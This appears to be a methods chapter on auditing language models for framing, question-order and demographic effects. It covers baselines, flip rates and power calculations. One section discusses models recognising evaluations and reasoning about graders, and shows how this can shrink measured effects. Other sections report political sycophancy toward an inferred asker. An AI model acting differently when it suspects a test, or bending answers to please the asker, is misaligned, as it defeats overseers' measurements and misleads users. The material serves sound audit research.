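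Conversations belong in an audit when order is the question, for example because a company uses a model to grade one job application after another. The auditor then needs to decide which effect to measure. Suppose a model says yes to B 40% of the time in a separate call. After question A, it says yes to B 70% of the time if it said yes to A and 20% of the time if it said no. If it says yes to A in 98% of conversations, its overall rate on B is

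$$0.98 \times 0.70 + 0.02 \times 0.20 = 0.69.$$

A split ballot of ordinary conversations measures the order effect, which is 29 points (69% versus 40%). Inserting answers, as Armstrong did, measures the effect of the earlier answer, which is 50 points (70% versus 20%). The model nearly always gives the same first answer, so users may rarely encounter this second effect even when it is large.

The first answer in each conversation can't depend on a question the model hasn't yet seen, so it can also serve as the result of asking that question in a separate call, provided the instructions are the same. This doesn't work if both questions arrive in one message. A third group of conversations that begin with an unrelated question would show how much of the shift comes from question A in particular rather than from having answered any earlier question.

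## Comparing a framing effect with ordinary sensitivity to rewording

Even with separate calls and a balanced answer format, a difference in answers between two forms may have little to do with the feature the auditor meant to change. Every edit also changes the prompt's tokens, and often its length and grammar, and any of these changes may affect the answers. For example, restating a 60% chance of success as a 40% chance of failure changes the number as well as the frame.

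In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) gave models emergency cases in which only the patient's name suggested race and sex. Google's Gemma 3 12B rated every other group's pain slightly higher than that of White men, by 0.03 to 0.12 points on a scale from 0 to 10. None of these differences was significant after correction for the number of tests, but they all pointed the same way, which looks like a small bias. However, the study used two names for White men. The other groups' ratings were on average 0.133 points higher than Greg Baker's, but only 0.010 points higher than Todd Walsh's. Most of the apparent bias came from one name, which the researchers could not have found if they had used only one name per group.

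### Three baselines

An auditor can find out how much of an effect comes from the intended change by comparing that effect with the effect of a change that shouldn't matter, or of no change.

| Baseline | What changes | What a larger framing effect rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat run | Nothing | Chance variation between calls |
| Added sentence | One irrelevant sentence | A reaction to any small addition |
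| Matched paraphrase | About as many tokens as in the edit under test, but not the meaning | A reaction to that amount of rewording |

The added sentence and the paraphrase are both *baseline rewordings*, as were the typos in the first survey-based study of language models.

How often a model changes its answer can depend on how much of the text is reworded. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, paraphrased 100 medical cases to different degrees and asked a small Llama model whether each patient could manage at home. The model changed its answer in 6% of cases when the paraphrase altered 5% of the tokens, and in 14% when it altered 60%. A framing edit is therefore best compared with a paraphrase that changes about as much text, because a heavier paraphrase can hide a framing effect and a lighter one can exaggerate it.

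### Swapping a patient's gender

Yang and colleagues first tested two models on 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, after removing those in which the patient's gender matters clinically. They swapped all gendered words, such as "he" and "she". Separately, they had GPT-5.2 paraphrase one random sentence in each question, changing about the same share of tokens as the gender swap.

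| Model | Answers changed by gender swap | Answers changed by paraphrase | One-sided *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 8 billion parameters | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 70 billion parameters | 7.4% | 6.0% | 0.04 |

The smaller model changed one diagnosis in seven when the patient's gender was swapped, and almost as many when the only difference was a paraphrased sentence. An auditor who tested only the gender swap would have reported that the patient's gender caused the changes.

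In the larger model, the gender swap exceeded the baseline by 1.4 points, but this doesn't show that the larger model is more biased than the smaller one. The smaller model's *p*-value implies a margin of error of about 2.6 points around its 0.8-point difference, so a true excess of 3 points would also fit the data. Yang and colleagues don't report a repeat run for this test, so it's unclear how many of the changes came from rewording and how many from chance.

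They then reanalysed MedPerturb, in which Gourabathina and colleagues had concluded in 2025 that gender and writing style influence models' treatment decisions more than doctors'. Two Llama 3.1 models read 100 cases and answered three yes/no questions: whether the patient could manage at home, should visit a clinic, and needed tests or a referral. Of the four edits to the cases, two swapped or removed the patient's gender, one added hesitant phrases such as "I think", and one added expressive language such as exclamations and "really". Four edits, three questions, two models and five measures of change gave 120 comparisons with a matched paraphrase.

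Five of the 120 results were significant at the threshold Yang and colleagues used, about 0.4%. Chance alone would produce about 0.5 significant results on average at that threshold, compared with about six at the usual 5%, so the five are probably not flukes. They aren't five separate discoveries, though, because all of them concern the smaller model's reaction to expressive language on two of the three questions. Neither gender edit produced a significant result in either model.

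The choice of baseline made a large difference. In 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the answers significantly more than a repeat run did. Only two of those 14 also exceeded the paraphrase on any measure, though the two tests use different statistics, which may explain some of the gap. Expressive language changed 10 more of the larger model's 100 answers about managing at home than the added sentence "A family member came with me to the appointment" did, but only two more than a paraphrase did. The expressive edits typically changed about half as many tokens as the original text contained, so the added sentence was far too small a change to match them.

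### What flip rates miss

Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability 95% on form A and 85% on form B. An auditor who records the model's most likely answer will record "yes" both times and measure a flip rate (the share of items whose answer changes) of zero.

Sampling one reply to each form helps less than one might expect. The two replies will differ with probability

$$0.95 \times 0.15 + 0.05 \times 0.85 = 0.185.$$

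But two replies to form A will differ 9.5% of the time and two replies to form B 25.5% of the time, for an average of 17.5%. The 10-point change in the model's answers has raised the flip rate by a single point. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, show that this holds for any yes/no answer. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities of "yes" and $f_A$ and $f_B$ are the repeat-run flip rates, the expected flip rate between the forms is

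$$\frac{f_A + f_B}{2} + (p_A - p_B)^2.$$

Squaring makes small effects even smaller. The formula also shows why an auditor should repeat both forms. Someone who repeated only form B would get a baseline of 25.5%, and would find that changing the wording altered fewer answers than repeating form B unchanged.

The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* compares the probabilities themselves, so it can register a change that leaves the top answer the same. If $P$ and $Q$ are the answer distributions on the two forms and $M$ is their average, then

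$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k P(k)\log_2\frac{P(k)}{M(k)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k Q(k)\log_2\frac{Q(k)}{M(k)},$$

where $k$ runs over the possible answers. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The move from 95% to 85% gives 0.021. That is small, but over many items an auditor can test whether the framing produces larger values than the paraphrase does. In simulations by Yang and colleagues, this measure detected moderate effects that flip rates almost always missed. It does require the model's answer probabilities, which some commercial providers don't release. Estimating them from repeated calls is possible, but chance then produces a positive divergence even between identical prompts, so the auditor needs a repeat run to know what counts as zero.

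Neither measure says which way the answers moved. For that, Yang and colleagues use a *signed regression coefficient*. Let $y_i$ be the difference in the log-odds of an answer between the edited version of item $i$ and its baseline rewording. Let $d_i$ be +1 if the edit goes in one direction (male to female, say) and −1 if it goes in the other. The model is

$$y_i = \beta d_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever the direction of the edit doesn't explain. The estimate of $\beta$ is just the average of the differences after reversing the sign of those with $d_i = -1$. Changes in random directions tend to cancel, while a consistent lean remains. In the example above, the log-odds of "yes" fall from 2.94 to 1.73, a shift of −1.21.

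Yang and colleagues used this measure to detect a bias that barely showed in flip rates. They gave Qwen3 models 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses and asked for each person's profession. In the 32-billion-parameter model, swapping the gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. However, the coefficient was about −0.5, meaning that making a biography female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about half a unit, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 38%. This shift rarely changed the answer because the model strongly favored one profession for most biographies, but it could matter more for people whose biographies are ambiguous.

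The evidence for this bias is overwhelming ($p$ far below $10^{-20}$), but the $p$-value does not measure the bias's size. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models as survey respondents, notes that a standardised effect can be large merely because a model shifts every respondent by the same small amount. Auditors should therefore also report the shift itself, in percentage points or log-odds.

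### Repeat runs in emergency triage

Models with similar flip rates can differ in how strongly their flips favor one direction. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) had five models rate the urgency of 9,346 pairs of emergency cases based on hospital records. The two cases in each pair differed only in the patient's gender and first name. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave different ratings in 12.0% of pairs and Mistral Small 3.2 in 12.7%. Per 1,000 pairs, DeepSeek rated the woman as less urgent about 82 times and the man about 38 times. For Mistral, the figures were about 61 and 66.

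Young and Matthews set the temperature to zero, which should make a model give the same answer each time. To check this, they sent 500 cases to Gemini 3 Flash twice. The rating changed in two of the 499 usable pairs, or 0.4% (95% confidence interval 0.05% to 1.4%), compared with 11.7% when they swapped the gender and name. They concluded that all their effects came from the changes to the text. The repeat run is decent evidence of this for Gemini, although it used a different provider's servers from the main experiment. They did not repeat the test on the other four models, and another of their results suggests that those models were much less stable.

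In that other test, Young and Matthews removed the name, age and gendered words from both cases in each pair. Judging by the example they print, this leaves two identical texts, so the test amounts to running the same text twice. The table gives the flip rates in both tests and the ratio of times a model rated the woman as less urgent to times it rated the man as less urgent.

| Model | Flip rate: gender and name swapped | Flip rate: details removed | Women per man rated less urgent: swapped | Women per man rated less urgent: removed |
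|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 | 1.22 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 | 1.00 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 | 0.99 |

(Gemini's 1.22 rests on so few changed ratings that it is compatible with no lean at all.)

If the texts without gender information were identical, DeepSeek changed its ratings as often between them as between texts that differed in the patient's gender. Comparing only flip rates would therefore have missed the strongest bias against women in the study. The bias shows in the direction of the changes, which were evenly balanced without the gender information but went against women two to one with it. The comparison is imperfect because removing details also changes the case, and a model may be less stable on the shorter version.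 That could explain why Nemotron's flip rate went up.

Bellibatlu and colleagues measured how much models' answers vary when the same prompt is repeated. They ran 16 invented medical cases through six models, most of them ten times, and recorded six yes/no decisions per case. At default settings, between 2.5% and 23.7% of pairs of runs disagreed, depending on the model. In one Claude model, the rate ranged from 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care to 17.9% for advising caution about a controlled drug, a decision for which the prompt gave no criteria. An auditor therefore can't rely on a baseline measured on another model, or on a different question put to the same model.

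At temperature zero, three of four models running on a local computer stopped giving conflicting answers to the same prompt. An OpenAI model on a commercial service still did so in 2.3% of comparisons. Even without random sampling, a model's token scores can vary slightly with the hardware and with the other requests a server is processing at the same time, because these affect the order of the arithmetic and hence the rounding.

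Some effects are much larger than the variation between repeat runs. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) reports that added influences moved models' choices on a set of triage dilemmas by 15.0 percentage points on average, compared with 1.1 points between two runs of the unchanged prompts. In the pain study, by contrast, changing a patient's race or sex altered answers more often than repeating the question did by a median of only 0.5 points. None of that study's 1,386 comparisons between patients remained significant after correction across the whole set. Six remained significant after correction within a single model and type of test, and all six favoured Black patients.

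### When a baseline misleads

A paraphrase may change the meaning. Yang and colleagues give two paraphrases of a message from a patient whose arms sometimes hurt after sneezing. One changes a "somewhat intense" ache to a "fairly intense" one, which is arguably worse. The other adds "or consider this urgent" to the closing question, "Should I be worried?", which could reasonably affect whether a model recommends a visit to a clinic. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that changes like these inflate the baseline and can hide a real effect. The added sentence isn't obviously harmless either, since a patient with a family member around may find it easier to manage at home.

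*Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a planned check of whether two paraphrases are equivalent. Three annotators compare them with the framing words hidden, so that the frame can't influence their judgment. The pair stays in the study only if at least two annotators consider the paraphrases equivalent.

The choice of baseline is also somewhat arbitrary. Matching the number of changed tokens treats "male" to "female" and "somewhat" to "fairly" as equal changes, though a doctor wouldn't consider them equal. Matching is also hard for long edits. When an edit changed more than 20% of the tokens, GPT-5.2 came within half a percentage point of the target in only 43 of 196 cases and changed too few tokens in the rest. A baseline that changes too little is too easy to beat, so the result for expressive language may be somewhat overstated.

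With only one paraphrase per item, the result may depend heavily on a chance choice of words, so it is better to write several and put each one in both frames, as the same protocol proposes. The auditor can then compare the gap between frames with the differences between paraphrases in the same frame. A gap that keeps the same direction across the paraphrases is unlikely to come from the wording of any one of them.

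An effect may exist even if it doesn't exceed a baseline. Yang and colleagues reanalysed DiscrimEval, a set of 70 decisions about people of different ages, races and genders. Describing the person as Black instead of White raised the larger Llama model's log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average. Yet none of the 14 demographic changes had a significantly larger effect than a matched paraphrase, and Yang and colleagues conclude that the demographic signal is indistinguishable from a response to rewording.

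That conclusion is too strong, because these tests ignore the direction of each change. Suppose paraphrasing raises the log-odds by one unit in half the scenarios and lowers them by one in the other half, while changing the person's race raises them by one in every scenario. The changes are the same size, so the tests would find little or no difference, although only the change of race consistently favours one group. Yang and colleagues say their regression doesn't fit this data set as directly, because each change compares one group with a fixed reference person. They could have compared the average signed shift from each demographic change with that from its paraphrases. Showing that an effect is negligible requires another kind of test, with a margin chosen in advance.

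A model can be inconsistent even when a framing audit finds an effect no larger than the paraphrase baseline. If a new frame and a harmless paraphrase each change 14% of a model's answers, and a repeat run changes 2%, the auditor can't attribute the changes to the frame in particular. But the model's answers still depend on wording that shouldn't matter, and removing the frame from the prompt won't fix that.

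## Who the model thinks is asking, and whether it recognises a test

A matched paraphrase controls for the amount of rewording, but not for the respondent's idea of who is asking and why. Survey researchers have worried about this for decades. An *interviewer effect* is a change in answers that comes from how respondents perceive the interviewer. In 1988, for example, Barbara Anderson and colleagues studied how an interviewer's race affected Black Americans' answers about race. A *demand effect* occurs when respondents guess what the researcher hopes to find and give answers that support it.

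Demand effects threaten a split ballot more than interviewer effects that are the same on both forms. If the same interviewer reads both forms and raises support by 10 points on each, the gap between the forms stays the same. But if respondents guess that the word "forbid" is supposed to put them off, the gap grows.

### Telling people the hypothesis

Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested this by giving the game away. They repeated five published experiments with more than 12,000 people online and told a random share of them what the researchers expected to find. In one experiment, people chose between news stories labelled with outlets such as Fox News and MSNBC. Some read beforehand that the researchers expected them to prefer the outlet friendlier to their party. Mummolo and Peterson then calculated how much this knowledge changed the experiment's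 effect:

$$D = (\bar Y_{\text{told},1} - \bar Y_{\text{told},0}) - (\bar Y_{\text{untold},1} - \bar Y_{\text{untold},0}),$$

where $\bar Y$ is the average answer, and 1 and 0 stand for the experiment's treatment and control versions. If people help the researcher, $D$ should have the same sign as the expected effect. In practice it was statistically indistinguishable from zero almost everywhere, and the one borderline result went against the hypothesis.

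Some people were also offered 25 cents for answers that supported the hypothesis. Among workers on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, the offer increased the effect by 14 points in an experiment about attacking a country that is developing nuclear weapons, and by about 5 points in one about welfare. Among people recruited through a survey company, even the offer of money made no detectable difference.

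Inattention seems to be part of the reason. Only 33% of people who hadn't read the hypothesis could pick it from a list of six or seven, and many still couldn't after reading it. Each participant also saw only one version of the experiment, so they had to imagine the other to work out what the researcher wanted.

A language model may lack this protection, because it processes the whole prompt every time and its training data may include the original experiment. Language models are also prone to *sycophancy*, fitting their answers to what the user seems to believe or want.

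### An asker nobody mentioned

A model can infer who is asking from the format of the questions, even when the prompt doesn't identify the asker. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) had six models describe who was most likely to be asking a set of political survey questions. The models named a researcher, pollster, academic or survey analyst in 94% of 353 descriptions, and cited the multiple-choice format as the clue in 91%.

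Vocabulary can also suggest who is asking. *Framing the Narrative* gave ten models pairs of questions that differed only in politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". On average, every model's answers moved toward the side that uses the term. The answers switched sides in 16.9% of pairs for the seven open models and 4.2% for the three commercial ones. Most of the commercial models' reversals came from GPT-6 Luna, which reversed in 20.9% of multiple-choice pairs, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 5.5 each reversed in no more than 0.9%. But such terms also describe people differently, so the models could be reacting to the description rather than the speaker.

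To isolate the effect of who is asking, an auditor has to keep the question fixed and change only the information about the user. *Framing the Narrative* did this with 2,700 invented user profiles. The gap between answers to self-described liberals and conservatives ranged from 0.61 points on a five-point scale (Claude Haiku 5.5) to 1.48 points (Qwen 3.6 27B). The user's race, gender, age and education had much less effect.

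Refusals complicate such comparisons because, if a model declines difficult questions from only one group, its remaining answers no longer cover the same questions for each group. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave usable answers to only 59% of the prompts with profiles, and failed more often when the user was conservative, so the study excluded it from this analysis. The gaps in the other models remained when the analysis included only questions they had answered for users of every ideology.

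Users can reveal their politics through a label or through an opinion, and models may react to one but not much to the other. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) had 13 models comment on invented news items. The prompts included a description of the user's political type, a user's opinion, both, or neither. A panel of three models, two of which were also among the 13, scored the comments from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

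Changing the label from left to right moved Kimi K2.5's comments 15.8 points to the right, but changing the opinion from left to right moved them 5.2 points to the left. Llama 3.3 70B's comments moved 4.6 points with the label and 10.3 with the opinion. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between susceptibility to labels and susceptibility to opinions was −0.76. An audit that used only stated opinions would have missed Kimi's large reaction to labels.

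The label effects may be larger than in ordinary use. Fu and colleagues told the model that the analysis was for a user "whose background is provided below", which a model could reasonably take as a request to tailor its comments.

### The same questions from a Democrat and a Republican

Törnberg and Schimmel's main experiment tested whether the best-known audits of political bias partly measure a reaction to the auditor. These audits usually give a model a political questionnaire and report that it leans left. Törnberg and Schimmel took their questions from the Political Compass Test (62 statements), the Pew Political Typology (25 questions) and Pew's American Trends Panel (1,540 questions for which they knew how Democrats and Republicans had answered).

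In April 2026 the researchers gave all the questions to GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1 without saying who was asking. They then repeated the two shorter questionnaires and the 500 panel questions that divided the parties most, with and without an introduction such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The whole experiment produced 30,990 responses.

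For each panel question, they calculated whether Democrats or Republicans had, on average, chosen options closer to the model's answer. Each model answered each question once with each introduction. The table gives the range across the six models on the 500 divisive questions.

| Stated asker | Answers closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| University researcher auditing AI | Within 5 points of no stated asker |
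| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The conservative introduction lowered the share of Democratic answers by 28 to 62 points, and every model went from mostly Democratic to mostly Republican answers. The progressive introduction raised the share by 10 to 17 points. On the Political Compass Test, the conservative introduction moved five of the six models from left of centre to right of centre, while GPT-4o stayed on the left.

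A habit of agreeing can't explain the left lean on that test. Törnberg and Schimmel count 36 statements where agreeing is the right-wing answer and only 20 where it is the left-wing answer, so a respondent who agreed with everything would land slightly to the right.

Chance doesn't explain the asymmetry either. Three more runs of the main comparison, and another at temperature zero, gave much the same result for every model.

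For the 30 most divisive questions, Törnberg and Schimmel also asked the models which answer "the person asking this question wants to hear". With no stated asker, the models named the option most favoured by Democrats 75% of the time and the one most favoured by Republicans 11% of the time. They named the Democratic option 87% of the time with the progressive introduction and 19% with the conservative one. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that the usual audit prompt implies an asker who wants left-leaning answers, and that the measured left lean is partly an accommodation to that person.

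### Does the left lean depend on the imagined researcher?

A simpler explanation is that the model may lean left whoever is asking and also move toward any user who states a political identity. A progressive user would then change the model's answers little, because they were already mostly Democratic (a *ceiling effect*).

The shares in the table fit this quite well. They started at 70% to 77%, so the progressive introduction could have raised them by at most 23 to 30 points, and it raised them by roughly half of that. The conservative introduction lowered them by about 40% to 80% of the maximum possible drop. The conservative effect is therefore larger even as a proportion of the maximum possible change, but by far less than the eightfold ratio that Törnberg and Schimmel report.

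That ratio compares average movements toward each party's answers, on a scale where 0 means an exact match. Answers moved 0.081 toward Republicans with the conservative introduction and 0.010 toward Democrats with the progressive one. A ratio with such a small denominator is unstable. When Törnberg and Schimmel averaged four runs, the leftward movement was 0.000, which made the ratio meaningless.

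The measure can also miss a move to the left. If most Democrats "somewhat agree" with a left-wing statement and the model changes from "somewhat agree" to "strongly agree", it has moved left but away from the typical Democrat. This could explain how the progressive introduction made more answers Democratic without reducing the average distance from Democrats.

Törnberg and Schimmel's next argument is that models with a stronger left lean at the start moved further right for a conservative asker, with a correlation of 0.80. They take this as a sign of accommodation. But the starting position is part of both quantities. Let $L$ be a model's lean with no stated asker and $R$ its lean with the conservative introduction, so that the movement is $L - R$. Then

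$$\operatorname{Cov}(L,\, L-R) = \operatorname{Var}(L) - \operatorname{Cov}(L,R).$$

If $L$ and $R$ are unrelated and vary equally, the correlation between $L$ and $L-R$ is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, so a figure of 0.80 is unremarkable. With only six models, it also falls just short of the 0.81 needed for statistical significance, even in a test that ignores the fact that $L$ appears in both quantities.

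The reported *p*-value of .031 comes from a test that reverses the signs of the six models' asymmetries in all $2^6 = 64$ possible combinations. Only two of these, all positive and all negative, are as extreme as the result, so the *p*-value is $2/64 = 0.031$, the smallest this test can produce with six models. The test is decent evidence that the asymmetry runs in the same direction across models like these, but it provides no evidence about the cause.

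The question about what the asker wants to hear is more direct evidence, but the models gave their guess and their own answer in the same reply, and a model that considers an answer correct may assume that the asker wants the correct answer. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked for open descriptions, the models placed the asker's politics at an average of 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative). Someone that close to the middle seems unlikely to want the Democratic answer three times out of four.

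The best test is to replace the imagined researcher with someone else. Törnberg and Schimmel tried this on the 30 most divisive questions, with introductions from "an ordinary American answering a survey", a student doing homework for a civics class, and a retiree with a survey from the mail. The average distance from Democrats changed by +0.035, −0.008 and +0.032, compared with +0.469 for the conservative Republican. GPT-5 alone accounted for about two-thirds of the shift for the ordinary American. If the models leaned left largely because they thought a researcher was asking, the retiree's introduction should have reduced the lean much more.

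Törnberg and Schimmel accept that the left lean is real under the usual prompts, and that they haven't shown it would vanish under a neutral one. Their experiment is strong evidence that telling a model who is asking can greatly change its answers, but much weaker evidence that the lean comes from the model inferring an asker when the prompt doesn't state one.

Some of the 28 to 62 points may also come from models treating "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one. An introduction from a researcher at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, is harder to mistake for such an instruction. It moved answers in the same direction, but by less.

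A model's political score can depend on other things besides who is asking. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested eight open models in 14 languages and found that the language, instructions and answer format also changed the models' results on the Political Compass Test. It concludes that a single run is an unreliable estimate of a model's politics.

The safest design for a framing audit keeps the introduction identical on both forms and repeats the comparison with several askers. With two askers in place of "told" and "untold", the formula for $D$ then measures whether the framing effect depends on the asker. The auditor should still check that $D$ isn't another ceiling effect.

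### Mirrored requests

AI developers also vary the politics of their prompts, but usually to answer a different question. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 paired prompts on 150 topics, with each pair making requests from opposing political perspectives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two replies were equally helpful and thorough, and separately graded whether they acknowledged opposing views and whether the model had refused.

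On the main measure, even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. The scores aren't fully comparable, because GPT-5 and Gemini ran without the standing instructions given to the other models, and Anthropic found that such instructions can affect results appreciably. Llama's low score also depends on the grader. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, replacing Claude with GPT-5 as the grader changed Llama's result most, partly because GPT-5 sometimes accepted replies that sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

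OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A grader model checks responses for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4o scored 0.107 for bias and o3 scored 0.138. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors.

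OpenAI found that charged liberal prompts produced more bias than charged conservative ones, but the prompts differ in more than slant. In the border example, the mildly liberal question asks why conservatives oppose immigrants, while the mildly conservative one asks about the costs of an open border. A question about people's motives may be harder to answer fairly than one about costs, whichever side asks it.

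Both companies published these methods in autumn 2025. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated in October, still refers to the same evaluation and gives no new scores. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), from April, also covers measuring political bias.

Mirrored requests ask for opposite things, so they can't serve as two forms of one item:

| | Example | What a fair model does |
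|---|---|---|
| Equivalent forms | A programme described by lives saved or by deaths, with both outcomes stated | Gives the same judgment |
| Different askers | One tax question from a Democrat or a Republican | Gives the same judgment |
| Mirrored requests | An essay for a tax rise or an essay against it | Writes two essays of equal quality |

A sycophantic model could do very well on mirrored requests by arguing enthusiastically for whichever side the user wanted. OpenAI's check for amplifying the user's view should catch some of this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness on Anthropic's test, yet in Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment its answers went from mostly Democratic to mostly Republican when the asker became a conservative. These results are compatible because they measure different things. Anthropic's test also used its standing instructions, while Törnberg and Schimmel's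 used none.

### Recognising a test

*Test recognition*, which AI companies usually call evaluation awareness, occurs when a model identifies a prompt as an evaluation. This could distort an audit if the model then answers more carefully than it would for an ordinary user.

Researchers can measure whether a model recognises a test by searching its written reasoning for remarks about being tested, although this will miss any recognition that the model doesn't write down. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports on a related behaviour, *verbalized metagaming*, in which a model reasons about how a grader will score or reward it. The card also lists evaluation awareness among the reasons for caution about its alignment results.

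Developers can also look in a model's internal state for signs that it recognises a test. Anthropic had an AI investigator examine transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2 with tools for reading that state, and a judge model then scored each transcript from 1 to 10. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or higher, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

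The 43% is the share of transcripts that scored 6 or higher, which means the judge connected the model's recognition of a test to a particular choice the model made. Transcripts in which the model recognised a test but did nothing about it would score between 2 and 5, so the recognition rate could be well above 43%. The transcripts come from audits of the model's behaviour in staged situations, and the rate for survey questions could be quite different. The post's main criticism is that Anthropic doesn't report in which direction, or by how much, recognition changed the model's behaviour.

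Outside auditors usually have to ask the model whether it thinks it is being tested, and the format of the question affects the answer. A forced choice such as "Is this a test? Yes or no" suggests the possibility to a model that might not have considered it, and the answer also reflects any bias toward "yes" or "no". With an open question such as "What is going on here?", auditors count only the cases in which the model mentions testing unprompted, so they may miss a model that suspects a test but describes the topic instead.

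These invented rates show why the auditor should ask the same question about real conversations:

| Question to the model | Audit prompts called a test | Real conversations called a test | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Open | 25% | 2% | 23 points |

The forced choice makes test recognition look more than three times as common, but the model distinguishes tests from real conversations about equally well with or without it.

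Multiple-choice options look like a test, as most of the descriptions collected by Törnberg and Schimmel confirm, so they may make a model more likely to recognise an audit. But a model that replies with one letter has no room to mention testing, so a search of its replies would find almost no such remarks. Open items could therefore produce more remarks about testing even if the model recognises them as tests less often.

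### What recognition does to a framing effect

Suppose a model recognises 60% of the calls in an audit, equally often on both forms. It shows no framing effect in those calls and a 20-point effect in the others. The audit will measure

$$0.6 \times 0 + 0.4 \times 20 = 8 \text{ points},$$

although ordinary users, whose requests don't look like tests, would face the full 20. Famous items such as the disease problem are especially at risk, because a model may recognise the experiment and know that consistency is the expected answer.

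Recognising a test can also create a gap between forms when the framing itself has no effect. If the model recognises form A as a test in 70% of calls and form B in 30%, and recognition makes a cautious answer 20 percentage points more likely, the rate of cautious answers will differ by 8 points between the forms.

Discarding the calls in which the model mentions a test would make the problem worse, because the form may have influenced which calls those are, and the remaining calls on the two forms would no longer be comparable. Mummolo and Peterson faced the same problem when testing whether people who guess a hypothesis show larger effects. They classified people by whether they had guessed correctly in an earlier experiment, which the later experiment's wording could not have affected. The effect was 6 points larger among correct guessers, but the difference was not statistically significant.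 An auditor can similarly measure how often the model recognises each item in separate calls, using both forms, and then check whether the framing effect is smaller on the items it recognises most often.

That comparison is only a correlation, since recognisable items may differ in other ways. To run an experiment instead, the auditor can copy Mummolo and Peterson's main design and announce the test in a random half of the calls on each form. If $D$ is near zero, with a narrow margin of error, announcing the test doesn't change the framing effect. Törnberg and Schimmel came close to such an announcement when they told models that a university researcher was asking, and the models' political answers hardly changed. But the models may already have assumed that a researcher was asking, so this may have told them nothing new. The auditor therefore also needs a version that looks like an ordinary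 request, with the question inside a plausible message and no lettered options, and should check that the model calls this version a test less often.

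## How many prompts and samples an audit needs

An auditor who finds no framing effect may have collected too little data to detect one. *Power* is the probability that an experiment will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. An experiment detects an effect when its result is statistically significant, usually on a two-sided test at the 5% level, which gives a false positive 5% of the time when there is no effect. The *minimum detectable effect* is the smallest true difference that a design would detect with a stated power, usually 80%.

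### One item

Suppose a model says "yes" 50% of the time on form A and 60% on form B. For 80% power, the true difference has to be 2.80 times its standard error: 1.96 to reach significance, plus 0.84 so that four results in five land beyond that line. The number of calls needed per form is therefore

$$n = \frac{2.80^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.85 \times 0.49}{0.01} \approx 385.$$

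| True rates on the two forms | Calls per form |
|---|---|
| 50% and 70% | 91 |
| 50% and 60% | 385 |
| 50% and 55% | 1,562 |
| 90% and 95% | 432 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many calls. Elkins and Chun calculated that their 30 calls per form were enough to detect differences of 30 points or more.

A small audit also exaggerates the effects it finds. With 50 calls per form, the standard error is about 10 points, so an observed difference must be at least 19 points to be significant. The audit will miss a true 10-point effect about five times in six, and when it does detect the effect, its estimate will be at least 19 points. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026), which measures whether further training changes a model's behaviour, reports a similar case. In a small preliminary run, harmful training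 data appeared to make a model's answers about 18 points more self-interested. With a larger set of new questions, the difference was 12 points.

The quantity $D$ shows whether a framing effect depends on who is asking. Measuring it as precisely as a single framing effect takes four times as many calls in total, because comparing two framing effects involves four groups of calls and each group adds noise.

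### More items or more calls

Most audits are meant to say something about a kind of question, so they use many items. Let $K$ be the number of items, $m$ the number of calls per form on each item, and $\tau$ the standard deviation of the true framing effects across items. The squared standard error of the average effect is then roughly

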